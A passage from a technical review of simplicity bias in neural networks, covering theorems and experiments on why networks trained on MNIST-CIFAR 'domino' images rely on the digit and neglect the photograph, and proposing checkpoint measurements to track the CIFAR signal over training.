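- *x*₃ to *x*_d are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (noise)

| Label *y* | Sign ε | *x*₁ | *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
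| +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | either | −1 | 0 |

The slab coordinate gives the label as reliably as the linear one, but reading it takes two cuts, one on each side of zero.

Using both coordinates would widen the margin only slightly here. Ignoring the noise, the closest examples from opposite classes are (1, 1) and (−1, 0), which lie √5 apart. The best boundary is therefore at least √5/2, or about 1.12, from every example, compared with 1 for a cut on *x*₁ alone. The gain is much larger if the linear coordinate is weak. With *x*₁ = ±0.1, the margin would be 0.51 using both coordinates and 0.1 using *x*₁ alone. Shah and colleagues state that their result also holds when the linear coordinate has a much smaller margin than the slab.

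### The theorem

The network in Theorem 1 has one hidden layer of *k* units:

*f*(*x*) = Σⱼ *v*ⱼ · ReLU(*w*ⱼ · *x*), where ReLU(*u*) = max(*u*, 0).

Each output weight *v*ⱼ is randomly set to 1/√*k* or −1/√*k* and stays fixed, so training changes only the first-layer weights *w*ⱼ. These start at small random values with standard deviation 1/(√(*dk*) log² *d*). The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *y f*(*x*)), which is zero for an example when *y f*(*x*) is at least 1.

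The theorem describes the weights after a constant number of gradient steps. With high probability, for every hidden unit *j*:

- the linear weight |*w*₁ⱼ| is close to 2/√*k*
- the slab weight |*w*₂ⱼ| is at most a constant times 1/(√(*dk*) log *d*)
- the *d* − 2 noise weights together have a length of at most a constant times 1/(√*k* log *d*)

The upper limit for the slab weight is only about log *d* times its typical starting size, so training has barely moved it. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the linear weight is at least √*d* times larger. The network also classifies new examples almost perfectly using the linear coordinate alone, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as a power of 1/*d*.

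### Why only one weight grows

In the part of training the theorem covers, every example still scores below 1, so all examples affect the weights equally strongly. When a unit's input is positive on an example, that example pushes the unit's linear weight by *v*ⱼ · *y* · *x*₁ and its slab weight by *v*ⱼ · *y* · *x*₂.

The product *y x*₁ is always 1, so all these pushes on the linear weight point the same way. The product *y x*₂ is +1 for half the positive examples, −1 for the other half and 0 for the negative ones, so it averages 0 and the pushes on the slab weight cancel.

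A unit is active on about half the examples, so with step size η its linear weight changes by η*v*ⱼ/2 per step and reaches *t*η*v*ⱼ/2 after *t* steps. About half the units respond to any given example, and their outputs add up to give *y f*(*x*) ≈ *t*η/4. This value reaches 1 after 4/η steps, when the linear weight is 2*v*ⱼ, which has size 2/√*k*.

The cancellation isn't quite perfect, because a unit with a slightly positive slab weight is active slightly more often when the slab coordinate is +1. If its *v*ⱼ is positive, this makes the slab weight grow. Shah and colleagues calculate the push as *v*ⱼ/4 times

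Φ((*w*₁ + *w*₂)/*n*) − Φ((*w*₁ − *w*₂)/*n*),

where *n* is the length of the unit's noise weights and Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. The matching factor for the linear weight is about 2.

In 100 dimensions, a typical slab weight starts at about a tenth of *n*. While the linear weight is near zero, the expression is 0.08, so the slab's push is 25 times weaker than the linear coordinate's. Once the linear weight has grown to 3*n*, the expression is 0.0009 and the slab's push is more than 2,000 times weaker. Learning the linear coordinate weakens the slab's push because the unit becomes active on nearly all examples of one class and almost none of the other, whatever the slab coordinate is, so the +1s and −1s cancel almost exactly.

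In the proof, the simple feature's gradient stays nearly constant, and the weight on that feature grows because every step pushes it in the same direction. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) misstates this when it describes the proof as showing that the simple feature's gradients keep increasing while the complex feature's fluctuate.

### How far the theorem reaches

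The theorem covers a single pass through the data, with a fresh batch of examples at each step, stopping just before the scores reach 1, so it doesn't describe longer training. It also concerns a network with one hidden layer and no convolution, trained on non-image data.

The proof also requires far more dimensions than the 6,144 numbers in a domino image. It needs √(log *d*) to exceed a constant that is itself above 14, which puts *d* above e²⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁸⁷. Constants in such proofs are usually far from tight, and the experiments with 50 coordinates gave the same outcome, so the mechanism probably works at ordinary sizes, though the evidence for that comes from the experiments rather than the proof.

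Photographs also don't cancel as slabs do. Averaging *y* times each pixel of the CIFAR half gives half the difference between the average truck picture and the average automobile picture. That difference isn't zero, which is one reason a linear classifier on raw pixels usually beats chance. By this argument, the photograph in a domino image should get a weaker push than the digit from the start, whereas the slab gets practically none.

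### Training without end

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, studied training that continues forever. Their networks have one hidden layer of Leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to zero, and train on the cross-entropy loss from very small weights. While the weights are small, each unit turns towards the average of *y* times the example, or directly away from it. For the linear-slab-noise data, this average is 1 in the linear coordinate and 0 everywhere else, so the early preference for the linear coordinate also appears with this kind of unit and loss.

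Their main theorem covers data that a single flat boundary can separate and that is symmetric, meaning that every example *x* with label *y* has a mirror image −*x* with label −*y*. On such data, the network converges to the flat boundary with the widest margin, so it is linear at the end of training as well as at the beginning.

The symmetry assumption excludes slab data, though this result resembles the domino result. In the linear-slab-noise data, every negative example has a slab value of 0, but symmetry would require a positive example with a slab value of 1 to have a negative mirror image with a slab value of −1. Lyu and colleagues also prove that on symmetric data the widest-margin boundary is flat, so the network loses no margin by learning a simple solution.

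Another of their theorems drops the symmetry assumption and is closer to the domino case. They take any dataset that a flat boundary can separate and add three examples of the same class. One lies very far from the boundary, so it dominates the average that the units turn towards early in training. The other two lie close to the boundary, far out in opposite directions along it. Even with unlimited training, the network still converges to a flat boundary, although a boundary with a wider margin now exists.

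That is the clearest theoretical case here of a network keeping a simple solution when one with a larger margin exists. However, the researchers chose the three examples to produce this result, and the network has only two layers.

### Gradient starvation

Under the cross-entropy loss, each image's gradient is proportional to *q*, the probability the network gives to the wrong label. A network that can read the digit gives the wrong label little probability, so it gets only a small gradient for learning the photograph.

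*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this kind of effect. It considers two features that appear only in one class, one in every example of that class and the other in a fraction λ of them. Training stops when the network is 99.99% confident in examples that have only the common feature. The network can then be at most 72% confident in an example that has only the rare feature if λ is 0.1, and at most 52% if λ is 0.01.

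This bound doesn't explain the domino result, because every domino image contains a photograph. With λ = 1 the limit rises to 99.99%, which is too high to exclude anything. In the paper's experiment, which is closer to the domino setting, a network was trained to tell dogs from cats after every dog picture had been brightened and every cat picture darkened. The network scored 100% on altered test pictures and 43.2% on unaltered ones. The paper attributes the drop to features such as whiskers being rarer than the brightness cue, but a feature can also be starved when it is present in every example.

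Suppose every image contains a digit signal of strength 3 and a photograph signal of strength 1, both of which always indicate the correct label. The logit for the correct label is *z* = 3*a* + *b*, where the weights *a* and *b* start at zero. Gradient descent raises *a* at a rate of 3*q* and *b* at a rate of *q*, where *q* = 1/(1 + eᶻ). The digit's contribution to the logit therefore grows nine times as fast as the photograph's, and both slow down as *q* shrinks.

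In this version the model receives the photograph signal directly. A deep network has to learn its detectors, so in a second version *b* is the product of two weights in successive layers, each starting at 0.1. Each weight grows at a rate of *q* times the other, so growth is very slow while both are small. The table gives the photograph's contribution to the logit, with time measured as steps multiplied by step size.

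| Time | One layer, with the digit | One layer, without | Two layers, with the digit | Two layers, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 2.18 | 0.03 | 3.05 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 4.57 | 0.04 | 6.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 6.90 | 0.07 | 9.74 |

With one layer, the photograph always supplies a tenth of the logit. Starvation makes its contribution much smaller than it would be alone, but the network still uses the photograph and follows the digit whenever the two conflict. With two layers, the photograph contributes 0.07 at time 1,000, when the digit contributes about 9.0. The photograph's contribution would take more than 100 million units of time to reach 1 beside the digit, and about 5 without it.

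Starvation can make a network rely almost completely on the digit, but only if the photograph detector starts out weak and has to strengthen itself. Even then, the photograph's contribution keeps growing.

Yunis observed a similar imbalance in networks for image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language modelling. The largest singular values of their weight matrices grew disproportionately during training. He uses this tendency as his working definition of simplicity bias.

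### Does more training help?

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) define the effect formally in *Gradient Starvation*. One feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the network's response to the second at the end of training. The one-layer example behaves this way if we add the usual penalty on large weights. Training then ends when the penalty balances the push, which leaves the photograph's contribution at *q* divided by the penalty's strength. A stronger digit lowers that contribution by making *q* smaller.

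The proof of starvation covers two features of unequal strength in an extremely wide network, whose output is approximately a linear function of its weights. The hidden features of such a network hardly change during training, so the proof does not cover the slow formation of detectors that mattered so much in the two-layer example. It also assumes that the two features mostly occur in different examples, whereas in domino images they always occur together.

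Their experiments are more informative about long training. They trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units on two classes of points in the plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that horizontal position alone separated the classes by a small gap, the network ignored vertical position. Longer training did not restore the curved boundary, and neither did weight decay, dropout, batch normalization, Adam or a different architecture.

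If starvation is the cause, keeping *q* from vanishing should help. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the penalty on large weights with one on large logits, which stops the network from becoming extremely confident. The network then learned a curved boundary with a wider margin. On coloured digits, where colour predicted the label in training and the opposite label at test time, the penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. (They tuned its strength on the test data, as they did for the methods they compared it with.)

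Yunis argues that this remedy works only when the simple feature is not perfectly predictive. Colour was sometimes wrong in the coloured digits, but the penalty also helped in the plane, where horizontal position separated the classes perfectly. It is unclear whether the penalty would help with domino images. In the one-layer example above, where all images are equally easy, a penalty on the logit would scale both pushes by the same factor and leave the photograph's share at a tenth. The penalty could help only if some images were harder than others, for example because unusually shaped digits left the network less certain.

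The choice of optimizer is a harder problem for the starvation account. Adam and Muon rescale each update, so when the gradient shrinks uniformly, their steps don't shrink in the same way. In the two-layer example, Adam would strengthen the photograph detector quickly. Yet Yunis's network ignored the photographs when he trained it with Muon, and the synthetic networks ignored the slabs when trained with Adam.

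The slabs have a separate explanation, since their pushes cancel and rescaling a sum near zero mostly amplifies noise. Something similar may happen with photographs. Once *q* is small, only a few unusual images still have much influence, and the network may learn little about cars and trucks in general from their photographs. But this is a guess, and the simple version of starvation doesn't predict Yunis's result.

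### Simplicity as compression

The explanations so far follow the weights step by step. Marty and colleagues instead ask which solution a network should end up with if it behaves like an ideal compressor of its training labels. The total cost of a rule, in bits, is

*L* + *N* × *D*,

where *L* is the length of the rule's description, *N* is the number of training examples and *D* is the average number of bits each label still needs once the rule is known. A simple rule has a small *L*, and an accurate one has a small *D*. With little data the first term dominates and the simple rule is cheaper. A more complex and more accurate rule becomes cheaper when *N* exceeds

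(*L*_complex − *L*_simple) / (*D*_simple − *D*_complex).

To apply this to domino images, suppose that the photograph predicts the label perfectly but that its rule takes an illustrative 1,000 bits more to describe than the digit's. At 95% digit-label correlation, encoding a label takes 0.29 bits when only the digit is known, and the photograph becomes the better choice above roughly 3,500 training images. At 99% correlation, encoding a label takes 0.08 bits and the threshold rises to about 12,400 images. At 100%, it takes no bits, so the digit remains the better choice however large the training set is.

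Marty and colleagues tested the account on coloured handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether each digit was at least 5, and the colour was related to the label. In one setup, colour was a simpler cue than shape but less reliable. In another, they flipped 15% of the labels, which made shape unreliable, and added a strip of black and white pixels to the edge of each image. The strip and the colour together predicted the label better than shape did, but only for a network that had memorized up to 100 different patterns.

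They trained small fully connected networks on training sets of many sizes and recorded when shuffling one cue began to hurt accuracy more than shuffling the other. As predicted, the networks switched from colour to shape in the first setup and from shape to the strip in the second. Across all the variants, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

This is good evidence about how the amount of data affects a network's choice of feature, but its measure of simplicity depends on the kind of network being trained. Marty and colleagues estimate *L* by training the same kind of network on one cue at a time and adding up the extra prediction error it makes before it has seen enough data, so a "simple" rule is one that such a network learns from few examples. The result shows that a network's choice between two cues follows from how quickly it learns each one separately.

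The account's prediction for the original domino images is consistent with what researchers found, but those images can't really test it, because it predicts that the digit wins at every training-set size. A test would need imperfect correlations and training sets of several sizes. The account also compares only rules that use separate features, so it can't represent a network that relies mostly on the digit and a little on the photograph. Marty and colleagues note that real networks moved gradually from one cue to the other, which suggests that such mixtures are common near the switching point.

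Their account also suggests why pre-training helps. A network that already has features for vehicles needs fewer extra bits to use them, so it should start using the photographs at smaller training-set sizes. This fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that the top half interfered much less with networks pre-trained on ImageNet.

### Early preference and lasting neglect

Theory explains well why networks learn the digit first. A digit gives a strong signal that points the same way in almost every image, whereas a photograph's simple signals are weak and its reliable ones take several steps to extract. Shah and colleagues' theorem, the early phase that Lyu and colleagues describe, and the starvation examples all lead to this order, although they involve different losses and networks.

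Theory does much less to explain why a deep convolutional network still hasn't learned the photograph after hundreds of epochs. In the two-layer example, the photograph's contribution stays tiny because its detector starts out tiny. But Kirichenko and colleagues found that a convolutional network trained only on digits also learns some features that respond to vehicles. To use the photograph, the last layer of a network trained on domino images would only have to give such features some weight. This is closer to the one-layer example, where the photograph gets a modest but steady share.

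A more general theorem, which Lyu and colleagues restate from earlier work, counts against complete reliance on the digit. It applies to deep networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant, including some convolutional networks without most of their bias terms. If such a network trains on the cross-entropy loss for long enough after fitting its data, the direction of its weights settles where no small change would improve the margin to first order, though that margin may not be the widest possible.

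In a fully connected network, each first-layer unit's weights then become a weighted sum of the training images with the lowest scores, with signs that depend on their labels. The unit's weights on the CIFAR half can be zero only if the photographs in those images cancel exactly. Slab values can be designed to cancel, but photographs almost certainly don't. In the limit of endless training, the photograph should therefore still affect the logit, although the effect could be far too small to change an answer and might have little to do with whether the picture shows a car or a truck.

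## How the CIFAR signal changes during training

A finished network with a decoded accuracy of about 61% may never have learned anything about vehicles, may have learned something and then lost it, or may have lost information that was present under its random starting weights. Telling which happened requires measurements before and during training.

An untrained network has random weights on all the pixels, so swapping the photograph changes its logit, perhaps by as much as swapping the digit does. Training must remove this sensitivity for the network to rely completely on the digit. Training might instead leave the photograph's influence unchanged and make the digit's many times larger. The network's answers would then still follow the digit, but the photograph would continue to affect the logit.

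Comparing two finished networks doesn't show how the CIFAR signal changed during training. Vasudeva and colleagues decoded the vehicles more accurately after training with Adam than with SGD, but the Adam network may have learned more about the photographs, or the SGD network may have lost more of what it had learned.

### What an untrained network already contains

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured what a decoder can recover before and after training, though not on domino images. In one of their datasets, small copies of one letter make up the outline of a larger letter. A decoder reading the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, identified the large and small letters each more than 60% of the time, against 4.3% for guessing. With an untrained ResNet-50, accuracy was only about 25%, so accuracy before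 training depends heavily on the architecture.

Their closest analogue to the domino images is a set of coloured, textured shapes in which two properties always occur together, so either one is enough to predict the label. When shape and colour were paired, colour was almost perfectly decodable from the trained AlexNet. Shape was much less decodable, and in two of the layers it was less decodable than before training. Texture also became less decodable than before training in one layer when it was paired with shape. The networks favoured whichever property had been easier to decode from the untrained network.

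So a perfectly predictive feature can become less decodable during training, which makes an untrained baseline essential for the CIFAR half too. But Hermann and Lampinen compared only untrained and trained networks, so we can't tell from their results whether the weaker feature's decodability fell steadily or rose before falling.

### How a few directions come to dominate

In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov offer a theory of what happens in between. They study networks with one hidden layer that start from very small weights and train in infinitely small steps. At first the output is close to zero for every image, so all images push on the weights equally strongly and the units don't affect one another. Each unit's behaviour then depends on a single function of its weight direction *v*,

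*G*(*v*) = (1/2*n*) Σᵢ *y*ᵢ φ(*v* · *x*ᵢ),

where *n* is the number of examples, *y*ᵢ is the label (+1 or −1) and φ is a slightly smoothed ReLU. *G* measures how well a unit pointing in direction *v* agrees with the labels. Units with positive output weights turn towards directions where *G* is high, and units with negative ones towards directions where it is low. Meanwhile, each unit grows exponentially at a rate that depends on the size of *G*.

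Exponential growth turns small differences in rate into large differences in size. Suppose one unit grows half as fast as the leading one and both start at 0.001. When the leader reaches 1, the other is at about 0.03. If both start at 0.000001, the other is only at 0.001 when the leader reaches 1. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that, for sufficiently small starting weights, only the units pointing in the best few directions matter, and that these directions depend on the data, not on the number of units. The result holds until the weights reach ordinary size, even if no flat boundary can separate the classes.

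The end-of-training analysis uses data with an XOR pattern, in which the points cluster around four directions at right angles in a plane and opposite directions share a label. A flat boundary can't separate these classes. If a four-unit network settles into those directions, which the researchers checked by simulation, then a large network converges to a scaled-up copy of it, and all the other units' share of the total weight shrinks to zero. In a simulation with 4,096 units, almost all of them ended up pointing in the four directions.

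Tsoy and Konstantinov describe this as the network forgetting everything except what it learned at the beginning. But the forgetting is relative. A unit's share of the total weight can vanish even if the unit itself doesn't change, because the total grows without limit. The XOR data also don't let the network choose between an easy feature and a hard one, since it needs all four directions. The theory therefore suggests that long training might strengthen a preference for the digit, but doesn't prove it.

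### Decoding the photographs at different epochs

To test this idea, Tsoy and Konstantinov trained a ResNet-18 for 256 epochs on the ten-class domino images. They shrank the starting weights by a factor of 32 to bring the experiment closer to the theory. At intervals during training, they ran test images with randomly paired halves through the network and saved the last-layer features, which they rescaled to a comparable size at every epoch. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the CIFAR class from the features of three quarters of the test images and tested it on the rest. They fitted it both with a mild penalty on large weights and without one.

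The decoder's accuracy on the CIFAR class rose quickly at first and peaked at about 45%, compared with 10% for guessing. The same training recipe on photographs alone gave about 90%. When the decoder predicted the digit instead, it was right about 99% of the time.

The penalized decoder's accuracy fell later in training. The researchers repeated the experiment with ordinary starting weights, and again with a 5% chance that an image's digit would not match its photograph.

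| Training setup | Late fall in decoded accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Small starting weights, digit always matches | 8.13 ± 0.80 |
| Ordinary starting weights, digit always matches | 6.43 ± 2.43 |
| Digit may not match in 5% of cases | none |

The first figure is the fall in accuracy between epochs 64 and 256. If accuracy was near its peak at epoch 64, it ended at roughly 37%, still far above chance. Tsoy and Konstantinov take the smaller fall with ordinary starting weights as a sign that larger weights help preserve information about the photographs. This is weak evidence, because the difference between the two falls is less than the uncertainty in the second.

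### Forgotten, or only outgrown?

Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that the network forgets its initial random features. This is hard to establish because accuracy first rose above its starting level, so the later eight-point drop could be the loss of something the network learned during the first 64 epochs. Accuracy would have to fall below the untrained network's to show that training erased useful random features, and the paper gives the untrained network's accuracy only as a point on a graph.

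The rise is ambiguous too. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that even features for reading digits might classify photographs better than random features. If so, the network might have learned nothing from the photographs. To test this, one could train a network only on digits and decode the CIFAR classes from it at the same epochs. Kirichenko and colleagues used this control on finished networks.

The unpenalized decoder's accuracy didn't fall, but its weights became about 50 times as large as the penalized decoder's. The mechanism Tsoy and Konstantinov propose makes simple features grow faster than complex ones, so a decoder needs huge weights to use the complex ones. They acknowledge that this doesn't directly force a network to forget complex features.

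Suppose the photograph's feature varies by 1 and the digit's features grow until they vary by 50. After the whole representation is rescaled to a common size, the photograph's feature varies by only about 0.02, so a decoder needs a weight 50 times as large to get the same signal from it. If the decoder is trained with a penalty on squared weights, the penalty on that weight is 2,500 times as large. The information is still in the hidden layers, but it is much harder to use. This may also affect the network's own predictions, because its last layer is trained with a penalty on large weights too.

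That penalty, weight decay, could also shrink the features directly, because it pulls every weight towards zero at each update. At the step sizes in this experiment, a weight that nothing else sustained would shrink more than a millionfold between epochs 64 and 256, though the network's rescaling of its layer outputs would offset some of the effect. The theory leaves out weight decay, so it may explain only part of the late fall. Both explanations fit the run with mismatched digits, since training on those images keeps favouring use of the photographs.

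Shah and colleagues, who reported the original finding, probably stopped training long before the equivalent of epoch 256, so their networks may have contained more information about the photographs than they would have after longer training. Kirichenko and colleagues trained for 500 epochs, by which point this information may have passed its peak.

The evidence that a network can lose something it had learned is clearer for the simple feature. Qiu and colleagues tracked small networks as they trained on synthetic yes-or-no data. When the simple feature agreed with the label about 60% of the time, it became less decodable as the network learned the complex feature. When the simple feature was highly correlated with the label, the network kept it even after learning the complex one.

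They also tracked decoding on images of cars and trucks paired with digits that matched the label 90% of the time. Across their datasets, refitting the last layer helped most early in training, so the features carried information about the harder half before the network's answers made full use of it. The original images need similar measurements, because a digit that is right only 90% of the time gives the network a reason to keep learning the photographs.

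### Singular directions: a different kind of network

Yunis writes that, with his method, networks "generically successfully pay attention to CIFAR", which appears to contradict the 2020 finding. But the networks that attend to the photographs come from the later rounds of his experiment, in which he blocked the singular directions that earlier networks had relied on, rather than from ordinary training.

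Yunis gave each perceptron 256 units per hidden layer and trained it with Adam and no weight decay. He planned up to 50 rounds and blocked directions in every layer except the last. He blocked nothing in the first round, and that network followed the digit. His experiment therefore confirms the 2020 result for the answers of an unmodified network, but it doesn't show whether the photograph affected the network's logits.

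He treats the top directions as the important ones because he found that networks trained for other tasks performed almost as well when he kept only the larger half of each matrix's singular values. He didn't run this test on a trained domino network.

In the late domino rounds, the swapping test gave roughly the results expected from a network that reads only the photographs and gets 70% of them right. Yunis attributes the change to the destruction of the digit signal, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary network uses the photographs.

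Each round starts from new random weights, so the growing use of photographs from round to round doesn't show how the CIFAR signal changes within a run. Singular directions are also an imperfect stand-in for features. When Yunis applied the blocking method to larger image classifiers, their combined features did only slightly better on new classes than those of ordinary networks trained from different random weights (30.4% against 29.8%). He suspects that the blocked networks had relearned the same features in other directions.

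Yunis tracked singular directions during training in networks for other tasks. The strongest ones settled early, and greater weight decay left fewer strong directions at the end. If domino networks behave the same way, the digit detectors would settle first, and traces of the CIFAR image would remain mainly in weak directions that weight decay can suppress. That would fit the late fall in the ten-class experiment, but nobody has tracked a domino network's singular directions within a single run to check.

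### Measuring every checkpoint

Two measurements on saved copies of one network, called checkpoints, would distinguish the possible histories. One is decoded accuracy for the CIFAR class. The other is the change in the logit when a truck replaces an automobile under the same digit. Researchers would need to take both from the untrained network as well, and from a second network trained only on digits. The patterns to look for are roughly these:

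| History | Decoded accuracy | Logit change from swapping the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned | never exceeds that of the digit-only network | no greater than in the digit-only network |
| Learned, then lost | rises above the digit-only network's, then falls back | grows towards "truck", then shrinks |
| Present at the start, then erased | falls below the untrained network's | starting response shrinks towards zero |
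| Kept but outgrown | falls only if the decoder has a weight penalty | stays steady while the digit's effect grows |

A real network could combine several of these. The average change in the logit would show consistent use of the vehicle class, while the average size of the change, ignoring its sign, would also include effects of brightness or colour. Comparing both with the change from swapping the digit would show whether the photograph's influence shrinks or the digit's grows.

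Checkpoints should be close together at the start, because networks learn the digit quickly, and should continue for hundreds of epochs after the loss falls below 0.01, in runs with and without weight decay. The two-class test set is small and leaves only 500 photographs to test the decoder. An accuracy near 60% would then have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a gradual loss of a few points would be easy to miss in a single run. Holding back 1,000 training photographs of each class for testing would halve that error.
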